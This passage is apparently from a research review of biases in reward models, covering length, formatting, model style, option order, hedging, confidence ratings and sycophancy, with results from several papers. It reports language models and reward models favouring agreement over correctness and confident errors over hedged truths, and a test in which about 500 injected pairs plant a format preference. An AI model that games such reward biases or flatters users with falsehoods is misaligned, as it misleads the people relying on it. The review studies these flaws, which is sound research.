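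Even within one prompt, a positive correlation is compatible with a penalty. Suppose the score is

$$r=q-b\,\ell$$

where $q$ is what the reward model gives for content, $\ell$ is length and $b$ is the penalty for length. Let $q$ and $\ell$ each have a variance of 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The correlation between score and length is then

$$\text{corr}(r,\ell)=\frac{\rho-b}{\sqrt{1-2\rho b+b^2}}$$

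which is positive whenever $\rho$ is greater than $b$. If longer answers tend to have better content, with $\rho=0.5$, and the model deducts $b=0.2$ for each standard deviation of extra length, the correlation is 0.33. Rewriting a solution without changing its content leaves $q$ where it was, so only the deduction remains and the score falls.

On ordinary GSM8K solutions, the newer models' correlations between length and score are close to zero. These correlations could easily fail to show a penalty that appears at 477 words, because the 64 attempts at a problem probably vary less in length than a solution and its verbose rewrite, and length may be linked to correctness among the attempts. On the AlpacaEval prompts, three of the four newer models still gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, perhaps because of their content.

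### The case that length carries information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects preferences mainly because longer answers contain more information. They treat the quality of an answer $z$ to an instruction $x$ as the sum of two parts:

$$Q(z\mid x)\;\propto\; D(z\mid x)+H(z\mid x)$$

The first part, desirability, covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, which do not depend on length. The second, information mass, is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. Repeating a paragraph makes an answer longer but adds no information.

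Most of the tests used GPT-4 as a judge, comparing altered answers with GPT-4's normal ones on AlpacaEval, so a 50% win rate means no preference. Answers that copied the normal answer three times had win rates below 50%, as did answers filled with broad, unrelated details, so the judge did not reward length alone. Answers written to be detailed won 65.8% of comparisons, while concise ones won 16.0%.

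The researchers also had GPT-4 write answers in five ranges of length and compared them with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate was 20.7% for answers averaging 146 words, 47.3% at 355 words, 62.6% at 541 and 71.2% at 708. It fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although the measured information was still rising.

Twenty-five people who work with language models made some of the same comparisons. They chose the detailed answers 61.6% of the time and the concise ones 10.8% of the time. They shared GPT-4's preference for detail, but specialists from the technology industry may judge answers differently from other users.

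Hu and colleagues then scored the concise, normal and detailed answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The paper presents this as evidence of length bias, but the human participants ranked the three versions in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the reward models are wrong. In nine of the ten models, making the normal answers concise lowered their scores more than making them detailed raised them, and people's choices show the same asymmetry.

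The decomposition is also a weak explanation, because almost any result would fit it. Conditional entropy measures how unpredictable a text is, so irrelevant details can raise it too. When a long answer loses, the loss counts as low desirability, and for the 913-word answers, Hu and colleagues infer low desirability from the win rate itself. The experiment with repeated text is more informative because it separates length from information without relying on the decomposition.

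The paper suggests that reward models learned to favour length from human labellers, and notes that chosen answers are generally longer than rejected ones in 14 common preference datasets. But at least some of those labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, because the 14 include versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 rated.

### The cost of removing length altogether

How useful a longer answer is depends on the question. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) contrast a request to "Explain to me like I'm five" with a question about what makes garlic spicy. The first invites a long answer, while a sentence or two may be enough for the second. They argue that penalizing length equally for both will make the reward model worse, and they tested this on WebGPT, a dataset of 19,600 human comparisons.

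They trained an ordinary reward model, two reward models with existing corrections and one of their own design. The first correction balances the training pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often. The second, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length and discards the length score. The new method, ALBM, keeps both but lets the prompt decide how much length counts:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+w(x)\,r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

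| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Errors when people chose the shorter answer | Errors when people chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The uncorrected model did worse than chance when people had chosen the shorter answer. Both existing corrections reduced those errors but more than doubled the errors on the other pairs, and overall accuracy fell by three to four points. Bu and colleagues call this overcorrection. It also affected a policy trained with the balanced-data model, making the policy's answers over a third shorter than before training. GPT-4o preferred this policy's answers in 25% of comparisons and those of the policy trained with the uncorrected model in 45%,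 though GPT-4o's own preference for longer answers may have contributed to the gap.

ALBM's advantage is less certain. With two other base models, it was more accurate than the older corrections but slightly less accurate than no correction. A pooled correlation also reveals little about how accuracy varies with length. ALBM's correlation of −0.02 in the table makes its scores look independent of length, but the model made far more errors when people had chosen the shorter answer. This could mean that the model still favours the longer answer within a pair, or that the better answer is easier to identify when it is also the longer one.

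Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and the others "length-neutral". The split depends only on which answer people chose, although the names sound as if they describe the question. A long answer can win because the question needed detail, because it was the only correct one, or because its length impressed the labeller. If labellers are biased towards length, a reward model without that bias will disagree with them and lose accuracy. Some of the drop of three to four points may therefore come from pairs that the labellers judged wrongly and the corrected model judged rightly.

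A separate test examines the claim about prompts more directly. On questions from Reddit forums about academia, cooking, baking and law, the researchers lengthened one answer in a pair and shortened the other, then did the reverse. They measured length's influence on the model as the absolute difference in accuracy between the two versions. The link between length and human ratings varied by forum, and ALBM's sensitivity to length followed this variation more closely than the uncorrected model's or ODIN's did. Because the measure ignores the sign of the difference, a model that rewards length would get the same value as one that penalises it equally.

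### How much weight length should have

Not every correction allows for useful length. Huang and colleagues assume that the true difference in quality between two answers averages zero whatever their lengths:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\,\big|\,|y_1|,|y_2|\big]=0$$

where $r^*$ is the reward without the bias and $|y|$ is the length of an answer. If this holds, any average advantage of longer answers is bias and a developer can safely subtract it. The assumption fails for the AlpacaEval answers in the study by Hu and colleagues, unless one is willing to say that people were wrong in most of the comparisons in which they rejected the concise version.

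A reward model can still give length too much weight when longer answers are better on average. In the earlier example of 100 doubtful pairs, length was a proxy for useful facts that the model could not detect. Once a model can detect those facts, adding points for length counts the same advantage twice and rewards padding that contributes no facts.

The summary edits from 2020 remain some of the clearest evidence that reward models over-weight length, because they compare the reward model with people on the same kind of change. People also chose shortened improvements less often than other edits, but they still chose them about 76% of the time, compared with 63% for the reward model. The WebGPT error rates are harder to interpret, because a model that detects little about content gains accuracy by relying on length.

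In the GSM8K experiment, the Ai2 model made the opposite mistake and penalized length too heavily. A reward model may reasonably deduct something for 300 unnecessary words, but this deduction was large enough that a wrong solution outscored a long correct one in 44% of pairs.

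## Which formats, wordings and writing styles do reward models favour?

Bold type and emojis are easier to test than length, because an editor can delete them without changing any facts. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied six such features: bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings such as "Sure". They first counted how often each appeared in the answers that humans and GPT-4 chose and rejected. The human choices came from about 50,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. GPT-4's choices came from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compared answers from 258 language models with its own.

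| Share of answers with the feature | People: chosen | People: rejected | GPT-4: chosen | GPT-4: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 7.6% | 4.5% | 42.8% | 16.8% |
| List | 38.8% | 31.7% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
| Exclamation mark | 18.5% | 15.8% | 23.3% | 21.8% |
| Affirmative opening | 7.3% | 6.5% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Emoji | 0.7% | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Link | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |

Looking only at bold type would predict GPT-4's choice correctly 63% of the time and people's choice 51.5% of the time, by the accuracy formula that Curci and colleagues use for such shares. For lists, the figures are 56% and 54%. Some of the contrast may come from the answers rather than the judges. GPT-4 wrote one answer in every AlpacaEval pair, so if it uses more bold type than the models it beats, bold type will accompany its wins whether or not the judge prefers it. Zhang and colleagues also conclude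 that people do not share GPT-4's preference for emojis and links, but the answers people chose contained each slightly more often than the answers they rejected, and too few answers contain either one to be sure.

### Deleting one format at a time

In a controlled test, the researchers removed a feature from answers that contained it and recorded which version each model preferred. With 200 pairs per feature, results between about 43% and 57% are consistent with no preference. The table gives the share of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting ties as half a win.

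| | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation | Link | Affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic (LLM judge) | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias (reward model) | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |

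Both judges favour every feature. (The paper reports 75.75% for GPT-4 Turbo on lists, but its count of wins and ties implies 71%, which still favours lists.) The three reward models also favour bold type, but all three penalise exclamation marks and two penalise emojis.

Two of the three reward models are built from the third, FsfairX. ArmoRM uses its frozen layers, and the OffsetBias model is FsfairX trained further on the OffsetBias pairs described earlier. This training reduced the preference for bold type from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the preference for lists from 68.5% to 84%. ArmoRM has no preference for lists and favours responses without links, although it computes its ratings from the same internal features as FsfairX. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model keeps the preferences of the model it was built from, or that training against one stylistic bias reduces the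 others.

These percentages measure how consistently a model prefers a feature, not how strongly. A reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so if bold type always added a hundredth of a point, the bold version would win every pair. GPT-4 could declare a tie, and did so on 53% of the list pairs. Score changes do measure strength. In the Skywork-V2 test described earlier, emojis changed the score more than five times as much as bold type did.

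A small imbalance in the training data could produce such consistency. In the 700,000 pairs used to train FsfairX, 0.49% of chosen answers and 0.61% of rejected answers contained emojis. If no pair had emojis in both answers and the answers did not differ in any other way, the best-fitting weight on emojis would be $\ln(0.49/0.61)$, or about −0.22. This penalty is slight, but it decides which answer scores higher when two answers differ only in emojis. For all six features, FsfairX's preference has the same direction as the imbalance in its data.

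The same explanation does not work for Zephyr, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. Its implicit reward favoured exclamation marks in 72% of pairs and bold type in only 37.5%, but UltraFeedback's chosen answers have slightly fewer exclamation marks and slightly more bold type than its rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preferences as consistent with its training data, but their counts support this for links and not for exclamation marks.

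Formatting can also outweigh another difference between two answers. GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. It preferred one, apparently for its more careful notation, but switched to the other when the researchers added bold type to it.

### A few hundred biased pairs

To see how much data it takes to create a format preference, Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing bold type or lists from a set of 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a small number of pairs whose answers differed only in format, with the formatted one marked as chosen, and trained a reward model built on Llama 3 8B.

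| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Even 0.7% of the full 71,600 pairs is only about 500. So few pairs were effective for two reasons. The cleaned data contained no examples of either format, so nothing contradicted the new pairs. Format was also the only difference within each new pair, so nothing else could account for the label. Five hundred ordinary pairs with a bold chosen answer would probably have less effect. The test pairs were also made in the same way as the added ones.

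This result can also occur without an attacker. A reward model trained on unmodified UltraFeedback pairs preferred bold type in 89% of the test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair that contained either format brought both figures close to 50%, but it removed 57% of the data and lowered accuracy on RewardBench. Adding a separate output for format, as ODIN does for length, brought the figures to about 54% and left accuracy roughly unchanged. Policies trained or selected with the biased reward models used more bold type and lists.

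### What readers think of the same changes

Zhang and colleagues did not show their edited pairs to people, so a 98% preference for bold type may or may not be an error. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes on five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote its answer to strengthen one feature. Comparing this rewrite with the original would mix the effect of the feature with other effects of rewriting, which might include smoother grammar. GPT-4o therefore rewrote the altered answer again to remove the feature, and the two rewrites were compared. This method, called RATE, cancels changes that both rewrites share, but not changes that come with the feature. In the paper's example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series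 of labelled items such as "Data Utilization" and "Diverse Applications", while the specific answer is continuous prose, so a model that chose the vague answer may have done so because of its layout.

The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated 100 questions that express an opinion, such as the view that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. These require expertise, so three of the paper's authors did the judging. Paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the other four features.

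The study tested four reward models trained on the Skywork version 0.2 data, including both Skywork version 0.2 models. On average, they chose the structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. They chose the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, so they did not favour jargon overall, but people chose it in only 20.9%. They chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs. They chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it in about 50% of pairs, while three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose it in roughly 75 to 85%.

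Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. Two judges choosing independently, one picking the jargon version in 47.5% of pairs and the other in 20.9%, would disagree on 48.5%. The reward models' choices on jargon therefore predicted the human majority's choices no better than independent choices would have.

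Human judgements of length and sycophancy are a weak standard, because annotators agreed about as much as they would have by voting at random. The paper scores a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three random voters would score between 71 and 75%, depending on how often they declared a tie. The annotators scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Their general preference for shorter answers is too large to be chance, but the majority vote on any single pair is little evidence of which version is better. Agreement was higher for structure (80.7%) and highest for vagueness (85.7%), which the paper's authors judged.

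### The link to the Skywork labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The paper calls these human preferences, but most labels came from the reward model ArmoRM.

ArmoRM's part in this is puzzling, because it showed no preference for lists in the test by Zhang and colleagues. It may instead have rewarded something that came with the lists, perhaps bold type, which it preferred in 98% of pairs and which language models often combine with lists. Alternatively, the structured answers may have been better.

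The researchers then measured how well the difference in a feature predicts which of two counterfactual versions is chosen. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, or about 13% and 1% of the variance. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify slight imbalances in the data. However, a constant weight on structure could also explain the rise from 65.5% in the data to 89.5% in the test, because other differences often outweigh format in ordinary pairs, while counterfactual pairs differ in little else. People also chose the structured version in about nine out of ten counterfactual pairs.

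### Training against a feature

The paper's correction adds counterfactual pairs to the training data. The researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They fine-tuned each reward model on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

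| Feature | Change in how often the altered version wins | Change in disagreement with people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 points | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 points | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 points | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 points | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 points | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly different from zero, although the intervals may be too wide because they were calculated as if the two tests used independent samples, when both used the same pairs.

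The method resembles the injection experiment with the labels reversed. The feature appears only in the rejected answer of each counterfactual pair, so the reward model learns to penalise it whether or not readers mind it. This helps when the reward model favours a feature more than readers do, as with jargon. On structure, however, the reward models already matched human preferences, and the penalty moved them away from those preferences. A developer who uses this correction needs human votes beforehand to know which features to train against, and a way to stop once the reward model favours a feature as often as people do.

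Training against the length, jargon and vagueness biases together also reduced them. The reward models then chose the longer version in 45.2% of pairs and the jargon version in about 23%, while humans chose them in 33.7% and 20.9%. RewardBench scores fell by about 0.9%.

### The order of the options

Fein and colleagues present two further biases as new for reward models. Neither involves visible embellishment of the answer. The first arises when a question lists several possible answers. LLM judges are known to favour the answer shown first or last. A reward model can't have that bias because it scores each answer separately, but its score can still depend on where the answer appeared in the question.

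The researchers took multiple-choice questions from four datasets, placed the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn, and measured how often the reward model scored it highest in each position. The paper reports deviations of 2 to 28%, although the smallest value in its detailed results is 0.8. These figures appear to be standard deviations of accuracy across the four positions, in percentage points. For example, accuracies of 85, 75, 65 and 55% would give a standard deviation of about 11.

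DeBERTa's accuracy varied by 15 to 27.7 points, the Ai2 model's by 5.3 to 10.8, and that of the Skywork-V2 model built on Llama by 0.8 to 7.6. The Skywork model's accuracy barely varied on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but varied by 7.6 points on grade-school mathematics.

In a second version of the test, the options appeared in a sentence without letters, so the scored answer was the same text each time and only its place in the question changed. On the mathematics problems, moving the correct option between first and last place changed accuracy by 24.3 points for the Skywork model built on Llama and by 18.2 for the Ai2 model. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, while the other four generally did better when it came first. Many users ask a chat assistant to choose between alternatives they name in the question, though few letter them.

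### Sounding like a particular model

The other new bias is towards text that resembles a particular language model's output. Such a style has no single marker to count, so Fein and colleagues measure it by probability. An answer resembles a model's style if that model would have been unusually likely to write it.

The calculation starts with the log-probability that language model $m$ assigns to answer $y$, token by token, given prompt $x$. Dividing by the number of bytes in the answer makes models with different tokens comparable:

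$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{\text{bytes}(y)}\sum_{t}\log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

This number is high for any predictable text. "Paris is the capital of France" is likely under every model and reveals nothing about style. The researchers therefore subtract the median value for a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x)$$

If model $m$ gives an answer −0.30 per byte and the panel's median is −0.40, the difference is +0.10, and the answer is more typical of $m$ than of the others. If every model gives it −0.05, the difference is zero. Finally, the researchers computed the Spearman correlation between this difference, $\Delta s_m$, and the reward across 4,800 answers that 24 language models wrote to 2,400 real user prompts. They did this for each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using the other nine as the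 panel.

The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each of the five reward models. Squaring a correlation gives a rough share of variance, so a typical model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in how answers rank. Each reward model also had at least one correlation of 0.2 or more in absolute value (about 4% of the variation), and the largest was 0.37 (about 14%).

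The reward models showed no general preference for the style of the language models they were built from. All five, including DeBERTa and the two built on Llama, had their highest positive correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style, and the one built on Qwen3-0.6B had a slightly negative correlation with its base model's style.

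Quality could explain some of this. Answers to which a capable model assigns a higher probability than the panel does may tend to be better, and several of the negative correlations involve small or old models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama 2. The correlation also pools answers to different prompts, which is a problem here as it was for length. If a reward model gives high scores on mathematics prompts and Qwen2.5-7B is unusually good at predicting mathematical text, the two will correlate even if style has no effect. The correlations remained significant when Fein and colleagues varied the correlation measure, the normalisation and the membership of the panel, but none of these checks compares answers to the same prompt or holds quality fixed. DeBERTa's correlation of 0.18 with Qwen2.5-7B is some evidence that quality is not the whole explanation, because DeBERTa barely distinguishes good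 answers from bad ones.

### Comparing the effects

The preference for bold type is the most consistent of these effects, but its strength is unknown for most of the models tested. Where rates are published for both reward models and readers, the two differ most on jargon and length, by about 27 and 26 points. Reward models prefer lists far more strongly than either, but readers prefer them to almost the same degree.

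Correlations between reward and model style can be converted to a similar scale. If rewards and style scores follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.1 means that the answer closer to the favoured style gets the higher reward in about 53% of random pairs, and a correlation of 0.37 means about 62%. These figures describe ordinary answers that differ in many ways, so they are more comparable to the 54% accuracy with which lists predict people's choices on Chatbot Arena than to the 98% from pairs that differ only in bold type.

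Human votes on the same answers exist only for the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, and the votes on vagueness came from the paper's own authors. There are no human votes for the edited pairs with bold type, emojis, exclamation marks, links and affirmative openings, or for the two biases from Fein and colleagues. This matters least for position bias, since the correct option stays correct wherever it appears in the question. The gap is most serious for model style, because readers who rated the same 4,800 answers might also like the style of Qwen2.5-7B.

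## Do reward models prefer confidence and agreement to correctness?

Rewarding a confident tone or agreement with the user is riskier than rewarding bold type, which doesn't change the facts in an answer. A false answer can sound confident and agree with the user when a true answer does neither.

### Hedged answers

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models score expressions of doubt. Let $C$ be a correct answer and $I$ an incorrect one, and let $+U$ mark a version that expresses uncertainty. The norm for hedged answers given earlier is part of a fuller ordering, which a reward model capable of the task should follow:

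$$r(C)\;\ge\; r(C{+}U)\;\ge\; r(I{+}U)\;\ge\; r(I)$$

Readers benefit most from a correct answer stated plainly, and a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. Any correct answer ranks above any wrong one, with or without a warning, so a confident tone should never make up for an error.

The questions came from a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, the knowledge test MMLU, the mixed tasks of BigBench, and PlausibleQA, whose wrong options are believable. A plain answer consisted of "The answer is" followed by the option, while a hedged one began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". The table averages the results over the four datasets.

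| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

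When comparing the same wrong answer with and without a hedge, all five models usually preferred the version without it. The only exception in an individual dataset was the Ai2 model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. (The paper's main text gives this as "22.6%", but its detailed results are in points.) The Skywork model built on Llama lost more than a third of its accuracy, falling from about 73% to 46%. DeBERTa lost the least because its accuracy was already only about 50%, the same as guessing.

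It is not always a mistake for a reward model to score the plain version of a wrong answer above the hedged version, because the model may estimate that the answer is probably right. Suppose plain wording deserves one point more than a hedge if the answer is right and one point less if it is wrong. The model should then score the plain version higher whenever it estimates the probability that the answer is right to be above 50%.

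This explains only a small part of the results. The Skywork model built on Llama scored the correct answer above the wrong one on about 73% of questions, but on about 95% it scored the wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. If both comparisons used the same wrong answers, then on at least two thirds of questions the model scored the wrong answer below the correct one and still scored it higher without the hedge.

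Fein and colleagues also split the questions by whether each reward model got them right. On MMLU, the same Skywork model preferred the plain version of the correct answer on 99.7% of the questions it got right and 98.6% of those it got wrong. It therefore penalised hedging almost as often when it could not identify the answer as when it could. The Ai2 model came closest to the desired behaviour on PlausibleQA, where the two rates were 84.6% and 23.5%.

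The hedge also adds several words that don't help answer the question. Newer reward models penalise padding in some settings, so part of the effect could be a penalty for filler rather than for uncertainty. Comparing the hedge with a neutral opening of the same length would separate the two explanations.

### Confidence ratings

An earlier experiment changed even less of the answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added an instruction to RewardBench prompts asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 10 after the answer. They then appended a random rating to each existing answer, from 0 to 3 for low confidence and 7 to 10 for high. For example, an answer on how to clean a car ended with "Confidence: 2."

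When two copies of an answer differed only in the rating, ArmoRM and the implicit reward of Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model trained with DPO, consistently scored the copy with the higher rating above the other. This held whether the benchmark listed the answer as chosen or rejected. When the chosen answer had a low rating and the rejected answer a high one, both models scored the rejected answer higher substantially more often than on the unaltered benchmark.

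The reward models probably did not learn to prefer high confidence ratings directly from the labels, because preference datasets rarely contain prompts that ask for such ratings, as Leng and colleagues point out. The models may have learned to score ordinary prose lower when it expresses doubt and extended this to the ratings, or they may associate high numbers with good answers. The scarcity of such prompts also means that ArmoRM could not have passed on a preference for high ratings when it labelled pairs for Skywork, although it could have passed on a preference for confident prose.

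Comparing high confidence ratings with low ones also doesn't show whether the high rating raised the score or the low one reduced it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) provides evidence that low confidence reduces the score, at least when confidence is expressed in words. Plain statements received an average reward of 4.03, higher than both statements that expressed certainty (0.82) and statements that expressed uncertainty (−1.86).

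The human preference data in that paper showed a similar pattern. Annotators tended to reject answers with expressions of uncertainty, but expressions of certainty were slightly more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Movva and colleagues likewise found that answers in HH-RLHF were less likely to be chosen if they deflected or expressed uncertainty. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues did miss more errors in assertive answers, but an answer can be assertive without containing expressions of certainty.

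Fein and colleagues repeated the rating test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers. For each question, they recorded which rating gave the correct answer its highest reward and whether the reward model had identified that answer. The two should correlate strongly if a model favours "high" only when it has identified the correct answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork model built on Llama, 0.27 for the Ai2 model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the larger and smaller Skywork models built on Qwen3, and zero for DeBERTa. The best model's scores for ratings therefore depended somewhat on whether it had identified the correct answer, although its response to hedging phrases on MMLU barely did.

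### What preference data reward

Research on agreement began with chat assistants, which often changed correct answers when users objected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when asked "Are you sure?" The paper also examines whether preference data could be a cause of this behavior.

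"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 human-labelled pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's views, and a regression estimated how much each feature mattered to people's choices. The regression predicted 71.3% of the choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

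Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether an answer was preferred, though not always the strongest. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry weight of 0.24, less than half the 0.62 weight on length in the earlier example of 100 doubtful pairs. A weight this small matters mainly when two answers would otherwise score about the same.

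A reward model scores an answer that endorses a user's false belief above a correction when agreement adds more to the score than correctness does, as with style in RM-Bench. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a formal analysis to identify a form of labeller bias that predicts when a learned reward will favour agreement over correctness. The outcome also depends on how well the reward model distinguishes true answers from false ones.

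### Corrections against persuasive errors

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Its training labels for helpfulness came from people, and those for harmlessness came from a language model. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model preferred a convincing answer that endorsed the misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation over the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the false answer 45% of the time.

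The 95% figure is partly due to the bare corrections giving no explanation. The test also favoured the false answers because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each one and kept the candidate that a related reward model scored highest, but did not do the same for the corrections. The false answers were therefore unusually strong in whatever qualities such models reward.

Another possible explanation for the 45% is that the reward model failed to recognize the misconceptions as false. The hardest misconceptions were those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, and a reward model from the same developer may well have made the same mistakes.

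A further experiment suggests that ignorance was not the only cause. A language model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were sycophantic. A selector that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have reduced this to about 25%. On roughly half of these misconceptions, then, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher. Across all the misconceptions, the reward model selected truthful answers more often when the conversation began with a request for truthfulness, so it could identify some truthful answers that it did not otherwise score highest.

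The effect depended on the candidate answers. When they came from a model that had not been instructed to be sycophantic, having the reward model choose from more of them, up to 32, reduced two forms of sycophancy: adopting an answer the user had suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained corrections to the false answers, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the false beliefs. Their errors therefore show that a persuasive argument can mislead a neutral reader. Users who already hold the belief may be easier to convince, but the experiment did not test this.

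### Suggesting an answer

Fein and colleagues first tested each reward model on questions without a suggestion and kept only those on which it gave the correct option the highest score. This made it less likely that a model would favour a wrong suggestion because it could not identify the correct answer. They then added a phrase such as "I think the answer is" to the prompt, followed by either a wrong option or the correct one. Ideally, the reward model would always favour the suggested option when it was correct and never when it was wrong.

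The last column of the table gives the average over the four datasets and comes from a separate analysis of questions that the reward model had originally got wrong.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% | 44% |
| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 0.6B) | 43.1% | 84.0% | 47% |
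| Skywork-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 23.7% | 95.9% | 44% |
| Ai2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 58.3% | 99.6% | 82% |
| Skywork-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 30.8% | 89.3% | 39% |

The Ai2 model is the most responsive to users. It accepted nearly every correct suggestion, including most of those on questions it had got wrong, but it also switched away from its own correct answer more than half the time. The rough calculation used earlier for RM-Bench can separate the effects of correctness and agreement. Correctness adds about 1.2 to an answer's lead, in units of the spread of score differences, for both the Ai2 model and the larger Skywork model built on Qwen3. Agreement adds about 1.4 for the Ai2 model and 0.5 for the Skywork model. The two models seem about equally good at recognising correct answers in this test, but the Ai2 model rewards agreement almost three times as much.

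A uniform bonus for agreement cannot explain everything in the table. The researchers selected questions so that every model had ranked the correct option first without a suggestion. But when the user suggested that option, the Skywork model built on Llama ranked it first only 89.3% of the time, so the added sentence must have affected the scores in some other way. DeBERTa fell to 60.2%, probably because many of its original correct rankings were due to chance. It ranked the suggested option first about as often when the suggestion was wrong as when it was correct.

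How often a model accepted a wrong suggestion also depended on the subject. The Ai2 model did so on 75.6% of the mathematics questions and 26.5% of the PlausibleQA questions. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the figures were 51.0% and 11.7%. The answers contained no working, so a reward model had to solve each mathematics problem itself to check the result. It may have been less able to tell whether those answers were correct, which would give the suggestion more influence on its scores.

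### When agreement is reasonable

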